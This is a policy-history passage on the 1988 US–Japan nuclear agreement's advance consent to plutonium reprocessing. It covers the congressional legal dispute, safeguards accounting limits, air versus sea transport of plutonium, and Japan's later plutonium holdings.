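The fuel remains under American control in France through the United States' agreement with EURATOM. Japan may send the fuel there only if it comes under that agreement when it arrives. While the plutonium extracted from it is in Europe, it must stay at a plant listed in Annex 1 unless Japan and the United States agree otherwise. The French plant may not enrich the recovered uranium to 20 per cent or more.

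Japan also needs American consent under the EURATOM agreement to bring the plutonium home. The United States promised to give it, and Reagan (1987) sent Congress the text of the approval together with the Japanese agreement. For every shipment of two kilograms or more, Japan must send Washington advance written notice that describes the transport measures and states that they follow the guidelines in Annex 5. The main agreement also puts plutonium in its highest category of physical protection at two kilograms or more. A smaller shipment, or one that departs from the guidelines, needs separate American consent.

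Annex 5 originally covered only transport by air. It requires a dedicated cargo aircraft, flying over the North Pole or by another route that avoids natural disasters and civil disorder. The plutonium must be in containers that can survive a crash, and armed guards who are not members of the crew must travel with it. An operations centre must follow the flight throughout. By November 1988 the governments had added guidelines for ships. These require a dedicated vessel that carries armed guards and has no scheduled port calls. Its cranes and hatches must be disabled so that nobody can unload the cargo at sea. An armed ship must escort it unless other security measures compensate for the lack of an escort.

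The conditions on moving plutonium are demanding, but they do not require Japan to show that it needs the plutonium. Smith's 1980 plan would have tied each shipment to a named reactor and an agreed schedule. The 1988 text requires only an acceptable destination and a secure journey. Once the plutonium reaches Tokai, a listed factory can make it into MOX fuel and a listed reactor can store and burn it without further American approval.

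### How Japan adds a new reprocessing plant

Annex 4 named the commercial reprocessing plant planned for Rokkasho, with a capacity of 800 tonnes a year, nearly four times Tokai's. To use the advance consent there, Japan had to move the plant from Annex 4 to Annex 1 under Article 2 of the Implementing Agreement.

Japan and the United States must first agree on a safeguards concept, a general description of how inspectors should monitor such a plant. Japan then settles the inspection arrangement with the IAEA, usually in a facility attachment, which sets out how the agency will inspect a particular plant. A temporary arrangement is enough if the agency is still carrying out ad hoc inspections.

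Japan can then send the notice. For Rokkasho it would have to contain:

- the owner or operator, the name of the plant and its capacity of 800 tonnes a year
- its location in Aomori prefecture, the type of nuclear material, the activity and the approximate date on which the material will arrive
- a statement that Japan and the IAEA have agreed on safeguards, and that Japan will maintain the required physical protection
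- a statement that the safeguards follow the concept agreed with the United States, with a description of their main elements

If Annex 1 already lists a Japanese plant with the same safeguards, Japan can refer to that plant instead of a separate concept, but it must state that the new arrangement is the same in all significant respects.

The United States has 30 days after receiving Japan's notice of a new plant to reply, and the reply may state only that the notice has arrived. American officials cannot use it to refuse, attach conditions or ask for more time. Once Japan receives the acknowledgement, the plant is added to Annex 1 and the consent to reprocess applies there as it does at Tokai.

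The agreement has no rule for what happens if the United States fails to reply. Japan needs the written acknowledgement, so silence would hold up the listing. But it would also breach the Implementing Agreement and, through Article 11, the main agreement, whereas under the old system an official could delay a plant simply by leaving a request unanswered. Under the minutes, neither government can change the procedure without the other's agreement.

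The United States therefore has influence over a new plant mostly before the notice, when the governments discuss the safeguards concept. Japan cannot truthfully make the required statement until the United States has accepted a concept. But the United States has a duty to cooperate, because both governments must try to develop the concept as soon as possible to avoid delaying the plant.

It is less clear how much of this work had been done by 1988. According to JAEA's handbook, the governments agreed on the concepts in diplomatic notes exchanged when they concluded the agreement. GAO objected that the advance consent extended to future facilities for which nobody had developed a safeguards concept. The two accounts may refer to different plants, since the procedure covers both existing and new concepts. For a plant with no agreed concept, the United States would be promising its consent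 before it knew how inspectors would monitor the plutonium, although it could still influence the method.

If the IAEA finds that it cannot apply an agreed safeguards concept in practice, Japan may add the plant to Annex 1 provisionally, as long as both governments are satisfied that the agency will apply adequate safeguards in the meantime. This gives the United States a real chance to object, but the governments must also make every effort to keep the problem from delaying operations.

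Australia, which supplies Japan with uranium, kept more control over its own list of Japanese facilities than the United States did. When the Embassy of Japan proposed adding the Rokkasho MOX fuel factory in a diplomatic note, it asked Australia to reply with its agreement if the change was acceptable. Under the American procedure, Japan asks the United States only to confirm that it has received the notice.

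A plant in Britain, France or any other third country can be added to Annex 1 only if both governments agree. Burning plutonium needs no American consent, but a notice moving a fast breeder reactor such as Monju to Annex 2 must state that its safeguards follow a concept both governments have accepted.

### When Rokkasho joined the list

The lists as amended in November 1988 still show Rokkasho in Annex 4. They do not date its later move to Annex 1, but the plant's history narrows down when it happened. According to TEPCO's *History and current status of reprocessing agreements*, the company's spent fuel began to arrive in 1998, and the plant started active tests, which use real spent fuel, in March 2006.

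Japan could store the fuel at Rokkasho without listing the plant in Annex 1, because the storage rule excludes plutonium still inside spent fuel. But unless the United States gave a separate approval, the plant had to be in Annex 1 by the time reprocessing tests began on American-controlled fuel. Judging from the rules and the timetable, it was probably listed by March 2006 at the latest. Japan would ordinarily have listed it by sending a notice, which the United States would then have acknowledged.

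### Suspending the advance consent

Article 3 of the Implementing Agreement lets either government suspend all or part of its advance consent to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation, or in the threat to its own national security, resulting from an exceptional event. The clause's examples are the other government's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its material breach of the treaty, its safeguards agreement or either of the two US–Japan texts. The clause introduces these examples with "such as", so other events could also qualify.

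A government may suspend its consent only in the "most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern". The decision must be made at the highest levels, so a single department cannot make it alone. The suspension must be limited to the smallest scope and shortest time needed. If the danger concerns one plant, the suspension can cover only that plant.

The minutes also limit the grounds for suspension. An event in another country does not justify suspending consent for activities in Japan unless it means that those activities clearly and significantly increase the danger. A North Korean nuclear test, for example, would not be enough by itself to suspend reprocessing at Tokai, however worried American officials became about plutonium in the region. They would have to explain why the test had made operating Tokai more dangerous.

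Before suspending its consent, the United States must consult Japan about the facts and whether a suspension is necessary. It must also consider the economic effects and try to avoid disrupting trade and the operation of nuclear plants. The clause sets no deadline for the consultation and does not expressly give Japan a veto, though it refers to dealing with the event "in a manner acceptable to the parties". Japan could use that phrase to claim a say in how the suspension works. The United States could answer that the clause lets either government suspend consent on its own.

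During a suspension, the governments can still approve individual activities, so in practice they return to case-by-case approval. The suspending government must keep the situation under review and restore its consent as soon as it can.

Article 13 of the main agreement provides that, during a suspension, nuclear material carried over from the 1968 agreement is subject to the new rules only as far as the 1968 agreement covered it. For reprocessing, this means the two governments would again have to decide jointly whether safeguards would be effective. If the United States suspended its consent, it would therefore regain its full right over the reprocessing of newer fuel, but only the narrower right it had in 1977 over fuel supplied earlier.

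The suspension clause is better suited to a sudden, visible event, such as Japan expelling inspectors or announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, than to gradual change. If Japan accumulated much more plutonium than it could use over fifteen years, while new technology shortened the time needed to make a weapon, each year's increase might be lawful and unremarkable. American officials could argue that the total had become an exceptional danger, but they would struggle to identify a specific event that caused it.

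Reagan's description of the consent in his message to Congress was stricter. He wrote that it applied provided that reprocessing and the use of the plutonium "meet and continue to meet" the criteria in American law. That wording suggests a continuing test, but the Implementing Agreement includes no regular review at which the United States must renew its findings. If American officials later concluded that a plant no longer met the criteria, they would need Japan's cooperation or a case strong enough to suspend the consent. The main issue in Congress became whether this arrangement satisfied the law.

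### Ending cooperation and demanding the material back

Article 12 of the main agreement provides a harsher remedy. The United States can stop cooperating, end the agreement and require Japan to return the material and equipment supplied under it, along with any plutonium produced with them. It can do so if Japan breaks one of the main control articles, ignores an arbitration decision under the agreement, ends or materially violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, or explodes a nuclear device.

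Japan has similar rights against the United States, with one difference that reflects America's status as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States gains these rights if Japan detonates any nuclear device, while Japan gains them only if the United States detonates one that used material or equipment covered by the agreement.

The United States can suspend its consent when there is a serious danger, even if Japan has not broken any rule, but acting under Article 12 requires a breach or one of the other listed acts. If Japan announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty but kept all its material under safeguards, the United States could consider suspension at once, though it might not yet have grounds under Article 12.

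Article 12, however, sets fewer conditions for ending cooperation after a breach. The governments must consult about corrective steps and consider the economic effects, but the article does not require extreme circumstances, a decision at the highest level or the smallest possible response. On paper, the drafters therefore made it harder to suspend the reprocessing consent than to end all nuclear cooperation after a breach. Politically, ending cooperation would probably be harder, since it would be a far graver step to take with a major ally.

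Either government, if it demands the return of material, must also compensate the other government or the companies concerned at fair market value, even if the other side's breach prompted the demand. Unlike uranium, separated plutonium has no ordinary market price, and Article 12 gives no method for valuing it.

Returning several tonnes of plutonium would take special containers, guarded ships and the cooperation of the government that held it, which would be unlikely if that government had decided to build a bomb. Enforcing a suspension would also depend on Japan, which would have to shut down its own plants. The United States could stop supplying fuel and equipment without Japan's help, and this would hurt Japan more while it depended heavily on American enrichment.

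The two governments can submit a dispute about either remedy to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding, but only if both agree to do so. Neither government can therefore use arbitration to force the other to wait before using a remedy.

### How the permission changed the work of control

Some activities still needed case-by-case American approval after 1988. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2019) concerned one of them, involving 28 kg of highly enriched uranium in irradiated Japanese reactor fuel. In 2011 the United States had approved a plan to cut up the fuel, dilute the uranium and reuse it in the Joyo reactor. Under the new plan Japan would return the cut-up fuel to the United States. Although this would remove the uranium from Japan, the department had to find that the change would not harm American security, publish a notice, which it did on 26 June,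 and wait until at least 11 July.

Under case-by-case approval, Japan had to persuade American officials to act, and those officials had to justify their approval under the law, so delay helped opponents of reprocessing. Advance consent meant that delay helped Japan, because its plants could keep working while Washington gathered evidence, consulted Tokyo and decided whether the circumstances were extreme enough for suspension.

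Congress lost more influence than the executive branch. Congress could review the agreement once, before it took effect. Afterwards, as GAO pointed out, the executive branch alone would monitor how Japan used the consent and decide whether to suspend it, without having to notify Congress.

| | Case-by-case approval | Advance consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Japan applies and waits for an American decision | Japan goes ahead at listed facilities and gives notice of new plants and transfers |
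| Who bears the burden of proof | American officials must justify each approval, using the case Japan has made for it | American officials must justify stopping an activity |
| What Congress sees | A report on each request to reprocess, or to return more than 500 grams of the plutonium, with 15 days of session to respond | The whole agreement once, with up to 90 days of session to respond, and no required reports on later activities |
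| How fast the United States can stop an activity | At once, by withholding approval before the activity begins | After consultation of no fixed length and a decision at the highest levels |

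## The dispute in Congress over whether the consent was lawful and safe

When Reagan sent the agreement to Congress on 9 November 1987, he said it met every requirement of the Atomic Energy Act and needed no exemption. Most members of the two responsible committees disagreed. In December, 15 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and 23 members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote to him in protest. The committees wanted him to renegotiate the agreement or resubmit it with an exemption, but he did neither.

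Critics argued that a single thirty-year consent was both illegal and dangerous. Some officials accepted only one of these claims; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, thought the agreement lawful but unwise.

### The General Accounting Office's objection

Dante Fascell, who chaired the House committee, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) for a legal opinion. GAO replied on 29 February 1988 that the agreement did not comply with the law.

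GAO first conceded that nothing in the Atomic Energy Act requires consent to reprocessing to take the form of a subsequent arrangement, the specific approval that section 131 regulates, or requires officials to review every request separately. It did see signs that Congress had expected separate reviews. Officials had reviewed requests that way before 1978, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of that year set up a formal procedure for subsequent arrangements and deleted a phrase that had let an agreement itself specify permitted transfers. But GAO thought this evidence too weak to make advance consent illegal in itself.

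GAO concluded that an agreement containing advance consent to reprocessing had to satisfy both section 123, which governs agreements, and section 131. Otherwise, officials could avoid section 131 by writing their consent into the agreement, which would make its tests pointless. The Nordic agreements passed because they sent spent fuel only to nuclear-weapon states and left the return of the plutonium for later approval.

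In GAO's view, the Japanese agreement met the requirements of neither section 123 nor section 131. Section 123 required Japan to guarantee that it would not reprocess without prior American approval. Japan gave the guarantee, but the Implementing Agreement gave that approval at the same time, for thirty years and for plants not yet built, which GAO thought left the United States with no effective control. Section 131 required a judgement about proliferation risk, and GAO did not believe anyone could make one covering thirty years. Over that period, Japan's technical abilities, the inspectors' methods, the time needed to make a weapon and Japan's relations with the United States might all change. Some facts were missing even for the near future, since the plutonium was to be flown from Europe to Japan by an undecided route in containers not yet designed.

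Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, made a similar point to Fascell's committee two days later. Under the statute, the Secretaries of Energy and State must compare the future risk with the risk at the time of the request. In *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, Milhollin (1988) argued that they can make this comparison only for the period their information covers. What they knew in 1988 could support a finding about Tokai in 1989, but hardly one about the risk in 2005 from a plant that had not yet been designed.

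This argument is strong against consent for unbuilt plants, but it also applies to almost any long-term consent to reprocessing in a state without nuclear weapons, since that too requires a prediction. GAO did not say how short a consent period would have to be to be acceptable.

### The alternative that GAO proposed

GAO accepted that Japan needed predictable terms but thought the Act already offered a way to provide them. Under section 131(a)(3), an agreement can set out the conditions for approving reprocessing, and officials then try to act faster on requests that meet those conditions. The approval still comes later, as a subsequent arrangement.

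The 1988 agreement would have specified the safeguards and physical protection that the United States expected for the Rokkasho plant. Japan would have asked for approval once the plant was nearly ready. The two Secretaries would then have made their findings based on the plant's actual design, and Congress would have had its usual 15 days to respond. Milhollin suggested a similar condition for accepting the agreement, under which no new plant would be added to the list unless it passed section 131 at the time.

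GAO's proposal would have solved the problem of predicting thirty years ahead, but it would not have given Japan the certainty it most wanted. The proposal offered faster handling, which the Act promises only "to the maximum extent feasible", and a new president could still have refused consent. Japanese companies would have had to spend billions on Rokkasho before they knew whether the United States would consent.

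Milhollin doubted that Japan needed more certainty. He told the committee that the United States had granted every Japanese request to use plutonium and had sometimes approved requests in batches. He was right that the requests had been granted, but a utility that waits months for an answer cannot plan on approval.

### The administration's reply

The State and Energy Departments had expected an objection under section 131. They reviewed the Implementing Agreement under that section as if it were a separate subsequent arrangement and concluded that it would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation over its thirty-year term.

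They also denied that the consent was unconditional, citing the requirement that reprocessing continue to meet the criteria in American law. Reagan repeated this requirement to Congress. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which wrote the formal proliferation assessment, saw no substantive difference between promising to approve reprocessing under stated conditions and approving it now for as long as the same conditions held. This was the conclusion that GAO most disputed.

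GAO answered that the two differed in who would judge the conditions later. Unlike the advance consent, a promise would still require officials to make findings and report to Congress each time.

The agency also argued in its assessment that putting the consent into the agreement gave Congress more time to review it, up to 90 days instead of the 15 allowed for a subsequent arrangement. The extra time was useful for reviewing Tokai, Sellafield and La Hague, whose operations Congress could examine in 1988, but of little use for Rokkasho, which had not yet been built.

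The departments did not plan to publish the usual notice of a subsequent arrangement in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. They thought it was enough that the agreement would appear in the Congressional Record and as a House document. GAO disagreed because the Federal Register is meant for the general public, while the other two are meant mainly for Congress.

The argument about continuing conditions would have been more convincing if the Implementing Agreement had included a regular check on them. Without one, the conditions depended on how strictly the executive branch read its own obligations. A case that came to light later gave the critics some support. Richard Kennedy, the chief American negotiator, had testified in December 1987 that the agreement excluded transfers of "sensitive nuclear technology", which by law includes important non-public information about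 reprocessing. According to a letter from three campaign groups, however, the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory was already supplying reprocessing technology to a Japanese state company. The department relied on an internal guideline of 1986, under which technology might not count as sensitive if the recipient already had an advanced nuclear programme. Glenn (1995), in *America's Sensitive Nuclear Technology*, told the Senate that this reading, which the department's lawyers had upheld a few months earlier, had no basis in the statute.

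The NRC, however, sided with the administration on the legality of the consent, telling Fascell on 24 February 1988 that the agreement met all statutory requirements, even though it wanted changes. Neither its view nor GAO's bound the President, and no court settled the matter. Each side had a respectable argument because the Act did not specify where consent must appear.

### What counts as timely warning

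The law made timely warning of a diversion the most important factor in judging the risk. The argument over how to apply this test to Japan had begun in 1984, when the Energy Department, with the State Department's agreement, approved a shipment of plutonium from France to Japan. It was the first major return of plutonium from American-supplied fuel to a state without nuclear weapons since the 1978 Act. The departments found that there would be timely warning, mainly because of Japan's political system and its ties with the United States.

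The NRC agreed that the shipment would not significantly increase the risk, but it objected to this reasoning. Its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, wrote that Congress had intended timely warning to be an essentially technical test, based on safeguards and on how easily a state could turn the material into a weapon. He argued that political considerations belonged in the wider judgement about risk.

Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, defended the technical reading in a paper that Glenn later placed in the Congressional Record. Weiss reduced the test to a calculation based on conversion time and detection time. Conversion time is how long the state needs to turn the diverted material into a bomb. Detection time is how long after the diversion the United States learns of it, and it is negative if intelligence reveals the plan beforehand.

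*Warning time = conversion time − detection time*

The warning is timely if it exceeds the reaction time, meaning the time the United States and its partners need for an effective diplomatic response. The table takes a conversion time of 21 days, the upper end of the IAEA's estimate for plutonium oxide, and combines it with three invented detection times:

| How the United States finds out | Detection time | Warning time |
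|---|---|---|
| Inspectors report the loss after a week | 7 days | 14 days |
| Inspectors need two months to evaluate a discrepancy | 60 days | −39 days, so the bomb could exist before the warning |
| Intelligence reveals preparations six months before the diversion | −180 days | 201 days |

Milhollin thought inspectors would realistically be slow to report a diversion. He said the IAEA designed its inspections to detect a diversion within the conversion time but not to report it by then, and that it took months to evaluate a discrepancy and tell anyone. He thought American intelligence might learn of a diversion sooner, but only by chance.

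The State and Energy Departments relied on advance intelligence, arguing that the law did not specify what information counted and that officials could therefore consider political, economic and technical signs together. They conceded that Japan was technologically advanced and already had enough material for a bomb, but said it would first have to move key personnel to the work and acquire special equipment and production facilities that it could not get at home. They expected these preparations to be visible in good time because Japan was an open society allied with the United States.

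Weiss replied that Congress had meant the timely warning test for the worst case, in which nobody suspects a diversion until safeguards reveal it. The Senate committee's report on the 1978 Act had listed a country's non-proliferation record, its security ties with the United States and the stability of its government as "other factors", separate from timely warning. Officials who also used these factors to conclude that there would be timely warning were counting them twice. Glenn, who had drafted the clause, told the Senate in 1978 that if timely warning was not clearly available, officials could still approve a request, but only if a strong combination of other factors made up for it.

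Gerard Smith, representing Carter in the same debate, had told senators in 1977 that the administration accepted the idea of timely warning but feared distortions if it became the only consideration. Glenn's wording partly met this concern by making timely warning the most important of several factors.

GAO took a middle position. Under its reading of the statute, political facts could count if they helped the United States discover a planned diversion before it happened, or if they affected how quickly diplomacy could work. An assessment of how fast the country could build a weapon was still required.

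Milhollin's more practical objection was that the agreement would give the United States no right to act if Japan abandoned its non-proliferation policy or ended the alliance, even if Washington noticed at once. He argued that the remedies depended on a breach, and none might occur until Japan diverted the plutonium. This overstates the problem, because the suspension clause also covers exceptional events that seriously increase the danger, and the NRC agreed with the administration that the United States could use it in those circumstances. But American officials would have to show that the political change met a very high threshold, and Japan could dispute that it did.

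The critics had the better reading of the statute, since a "foremost" factor means little if a friendly government satisfies it automatically. But the administration was probably right about Japan. The IAEA's short conversion times assume that the other preparations are complete, and a Japanese government would have struggled to hide them. On Weiss's reading, the Secretaries could have admitted that Japan failed the test on timing alone and then approved the agreement because of Japan's record and the alliance. But they would have had to make that case openly and for a thirty-year period, and political ties are among the hardest things to predict that far ahead.

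Milhollin worried less about the Japanese government than about Japanese companies. In West Germany, investigators had recently found that managers in the nuclear industry had paid bribes and shipped plutonium in drums not authorised to carry it. In Japan, a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union. The alliance with Japan would not stop a corrupt manager from stealing plutonium, and the timely-warning test hardly addresses such theft because it measures how fast a state could build a bomb. Protection against theft depends on guards and accurate accounting of the plutonium.

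### How much plutonium the accounts could miss

A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in liquids and powders, so inspectors have to measure it rather than count it as they would fuel rods. Milhollin said that even the best measurements theoretically possible would be uncertain by one per cent in either direction.

At Rokkasho's planned output of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the records showed that 8,000 kg entered the process and inspectors found 7,940 kg in the product and waste, the 60 kg difference would be more than seven significant quantities but still within the measurement error. The inspectors could not tell whether someone had taken the plutonium or the measurements were off.

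A loss has to be much larger than 80 kg before inspectors can be confident of detecting it. If the one per cent is a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely errors spread, then about a third of years with no real loss would still show a discrepancy of more than 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a real loss and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

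This is consistent with a warning Milhollin attributed to the NRC that 200 to 300 kg a year could remain unaccounted for. The NRC was more cautious in its own letter to Fascell. It understood that the inspection goal for a large reprocessing plant, meaning the loss inspectors should be able to detect, could be "over a hundred kilograms of plutonium per year" under international standards at the time. Even 100 kg is more than twelve significant quantities, and the commission questioned whether such a goal was acceptable.

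The letter also helps explain the safeguards concepts attached to the agreement, which covered each type of plant. Some of their requirements were fairly specific, but the concepts mostly did not specify how well the measures had to work. They called for safeguards that would enable the IAEA to meet its inspection goals, but set no limit on those goals. A new plant could therefore fit the agreed concept and still lose track of an unacceptable amount of plutonium, and the United States would still have to acknowledge Japan's notice. The NRC would have preferred numerical standards in the agreement or, failing that, a right for the United States to approve each plant's safeguards separately.

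One measure in the concepts was near-real-time accounting, in which the operator draws up a balance every few days or weeks instead of once or twice a year. With a monthly balance, about 667 kg would pass through the plant between balances. One per cent of that is 6.7 kg, so by the same reasoning inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg, if they could measure exactly what was still inside the equipment. That is far less than 264 kg but still nearly three significant quantities, and someone removing 2 kg a month would be harder to catch. The NRC noted that nobody had yet shown that the method would be accurate enough.

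Milhollin warned that over the life of the agreement the unaccounted-for material would be enough for hundreds of bombs. Whether that is right depends on whether the measurement errors are systematic or random. If a badly calibrated instrument caused the same 80 kg error every year, the error would total 1,600 kg over twenty years, or 200 significant quantities. Random errors partly cancel out, so the total uncertainty would be about 360 kg, or 45 significant quantities.

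The calculation shows that the accounts alone could not have proved that no plutonium was missing. It does not show that any would go missing, because someone would still have to get it past the guards, cameras and inspectors. Reagan told Congress that the agreement contained the most advanced safeguards and security concepts of any so far. Under case-by-case approval, the United States could have made its consent depend on better instruments as they became available. Milhollin pointed out that Japan would have to consent to any such change under the new agreement.

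### Divisions within the government

The State and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported the agreement. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed it, so critics in Congress could quote the government's own experts.

The NRC complained that nobody had consulted it while the agreement was being drafted. Besides its doubts about future plants, it disliked some of the rights Japan had gained. Under certain conditions, Japan could demand plutonium that American reactors had produced using Japanese components. The commission saw no reason why a nuclear-weapon state should ever hand plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons, even if the situation was unlikely to arise. It also thought that tracking Japanese components through American power stations would burden the industry for little benefit, and it was unsure whether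 it had the legal authority to require this.

The Pentagon's opposition faded after Weinberger left office in November 1987. His successor, Frank Carlucci, had been Reagan's national security adviser while the White House was deciding between the departments, and he became secretary after Reagan had approved the agreement. The change of secretary is the most likely explanation for the department's new position. There was some confusion about that position at the time. At the end of February GAO still recorded that the Secretary of Defense had opposed the agreement, while Milhollin, two days later, named only the former secretary as an opponent. The Pentagon still had some concerns, and in March it produced a study of how to protect the plutonium on its way to Japan.

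Glenn led the criticism in the Senate. Paul Leventhal, president of the Nuclear Control Institute, told the House committee that the agreement was "illegal and dangerous", according to *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Terrorism*, a summary by the Canadian peace group Science for Peace. Mike Mansfield, still ambassador in Tokyo, supported the agreement, as did Gerard Smith, who had proposed long-term approvals in 1980. The Congressional Record printed Smith's article "Sound Nuclear Accord With Japan" on the day the Senate voted (index entry *Smith, Gerard C*, 1988).

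Supporters also argued that the agreement would protect nuclear trade with Japan. Reagan said that American nuclear exports to Japan could reach $1 billion or more a year. Milhollin replied that Japan was expected to buy only $260 million to $435 million a year of American enrichment and almost no American uranium. By Leventhal's count, that was still nearly a quarter of the Energy Department's business. The world had twice as much enrichment capacity as it needed, and Japan could cancel its contracts without penalty after 1995. Leventhal thought Japan would decide whether to keep buying based on how reliable American enrichment was, whatever happened to the plutonium agreement. Milhollin added that plutonium fuel would replace some of the American fuel Japan was buying, so the agreement might reduce trade.

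He wanted to keep the 1968 agreement. More than 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium was under American control, and he expected the share to stay above 75 per cent for the rest of the century. He assumed that the United States could stop reprocessing under the old agreement whenever it liked, but the agreement's clause on reprocessing in Japan concerned only safeguards. A refusal on other grounds would have restarted the Tokai dispute. The clause would, however, have allowed a refusal over the accounting problem at Rokkasho.

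### Why opponents needed a new law

Reagan had not exempted the agreement from any requirement, so opponents could stop it only by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, and they would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

In January 1988 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a concurrent resolution stating that the consent was inconsistent with section 123 and that Reagan must renegotiate the agreement or resubmit it with an exemption. Such a resolution expresses the opinion of Congress and does not bind the President. The committee could also cite a 1985 House report, which said Congress expected a president to submit an exemption if either committee thought one necessary, but that expectation did not have the force of law. The Congressional Research Service concluded that only new legislation could require case-by-case approval or stop the agreement. GAO agreed,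 although it thought the agreement illegal.

Timing made disapproval even harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Russia* (2008), which discusses a later agreement, explains that the President has ten days to act on a bill. Congress therefore needs to pass a disapproval resolution more than ten days before the review period ends, or it may have no time left to override a veto.

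On 21 March 1988, the Senate rejected Joint Resolution 241, which would have disapproved the agreement, by 53 votes to 30, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 486*. With 83 senators voting, opponents of the agreement would have needed 42 votes to pass the resolution and 56 to override a veto.

The opponents fell well short of a simple majority, which suggests that the procedure alone did not decide the outcome. It is less clear what the senators thought of GAO's argument. Some may have considered the agreement lawful, and others may have doubted that it was but been unwilling to reject a treaty partner with a good non-proliferation record. If Reagan had sought an exemption, those doubts would have mattered more, because supporters would have had to win votes in both houses.

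### From aircraft to ships

The opponents had more effect on how the plutonium would travel. In 1984 a ship took five weeks to carry about 250 kg from France to Japan. Milhollin said the original plan was to send it through the Strait of Malacca on a freighter with one or two guards, which satisfied the international guideline. The United States used its consent right to delay the shipment until Japanese, French and American warships could escort it and satellites could monitor it. That year, fifteen members of Congress asked the administration to have plutonium sent by air instead of by sea. The new agreement provided for air transport, and the dispute then shifted to Alaska.

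A loaded Boeing 747 could not fly from Europe to Japan over the Pole without refuelling, and Anchorage was the obvious place to stop. In supporting papers for the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Committee Report* (1987), the Nuclear Control Institute estimated that European plants would separate about 5,950 kg of plutonium oxide a year for Japan by the late 1990s. At roughly 250 kg a flight, at least 23 flights a year would land in Alaska, about one every two weeks.

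Nobody had a suitable container for shipping plutonium by air. A 1975 law barred the NRC from licensing such shipments until it had certified a container that could survive the crash and explosion of a high-flying aircraft. The commission's test required an impact at 422 feet per second, while the international standard required only 44, with about one-ninetieth of the energy. A 5,000-pound prototype designed for 6 to 7 kg of plutonium oxide had failed the stricter test in 1986. As a container gets bigger, its weight grows faster than its strength, and one engineer told the institute that a large crash-proof version would never exist.

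The stricter standard might not have applied. The administration seemed to regard a refuelling stop as neither an import nor a domestic shipment, because the plutonium would be travelling between two foreign countries. In that case, the Energy and Transportation Departments could have accepted the weaker international standard.

In April 1987 Alaska's governor, Steve Cowper, wrote to Secretary of State George Shultz asking for a full environmental study before the agreement went to Congress. He argued that once Congress had approved thirty years of flights, nobody would examine the alternatives objectively. State Department officials thought it was too early for a study because the flight details were not settled. A resolution in the Alaska State Legislature opposed the whole agreement and asked the governor to keep the flights out of state airports as far as the law allowed.

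The administration then proposed a non-stop Arctic route that avoided land in Alaska and Canada. Science for Peace reported that this reduced the Alaskan opposition, although the aircraft would have to pass through the narrow Bering Strait, close to Soviet airspace. The new route did not solve the problem of the container.

By the summer of 1988 the administration had decided in principle to let Japan use ships. Members of both houses protested to Reagan on 4 August, in a letter filed with Bradburne (1988), *Briefing on Japanese Subsequent Arrangement*. They quoted a March study in which the Pentagon preferred polar flights. The Pentagon considered a ship vulnerable throughout its voyage, especially in straits and near coasts, and noted that an escort would take warships away from other duties. It warned that even with every precaution, nobody could guarantee the cargo against an attack by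 small, fast boats. The members wanted Japan to pay for an armed naval escort for every shipment, without American ships. They also argued that approving sea transport for several years in advance would violate section 131, since officials could not judge future terrorist threats.

The critics saw dangers in shipping the plutonium by either air or sea. A plane crash could scatter it over a populated area, so they had insisted on a safe container, but engineers could not build one. A long sea voyage would give attackers more time, and most of the letter's signatories still preferred aircraft if a safe container became available. They asked the administration to wait, but Japan's plutonium was accumulating in Europe.

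The change to ships had to go through the subsequent-arrangement procedure, unlike a new reprocessing plant. John Bradburne, who handled the NRC's relations with Congress, recorded in September that the administration would give the House committee's staff a classified briefing on the change. The governments added the guidelines for ships that autumn. In 1992 a Japanese ship left Cherbourg with about a ton of plutonium, and *Japan Needs to Change Its Nuclear Course*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted the Pentagon's 1988 warning against such a voyage.

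## Japan's plutonium programme under the consent

Japan's plans in 1988 would have left little surplus plutonium. Japan planned to open the Monju breeder reactor and the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. In its 1987 long-term programme, the government expected breeders to become commercial between about 2020 and 2030, with ordinary reactors burning MOX fuel in the meantime. By late 2026 Monju had closed, Rokkasho had not opened, only four ordinary reactors could burn MOX fuel, and Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium.

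### The stock since 1993

Japan has published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994. The Cabinet Office issued the latest figures on 5 August in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026).

| End of year | Total (tonnes) | In Japan | In Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | about 11 | about 5 | about 6 |
| 2017 | 47.3 | 10.5 | 36.7 |
| 2024 | 44.4 | 8.6 | 35.8 |
| 2025 | 44.4 | 9.9 | 34.5 |

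Most of the growth in Japan's plutonium stock took place in Europe, where British and French plants reprocessed spent fuel sent by Japanese utilities. The stock peaked at about 48 tonnes in the mid-2010s. It has fallen slowly since, but not always because reactors used plutonium. In 2024 Japan loaded no MOX fuel, yet the stock shrank by 45 kg. Matsukubo, in *Reference Material*, a commentary for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, attributes this mainly to radioactive decay and to operators writing off plutonium stuck in waste. About 12 per cent of reactor-grade plutonium is plutonium-241, half of which decays in just over 14 years.

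In 2025 Japan again neither separated nor used any plutonium. The amount of plutonium in the country rose by 1.3 tonnes because a French factory had made that amount into fuel for the Takahama power station and shipped it to Japan.

### The 1992–93 shipment and the failure of Monju

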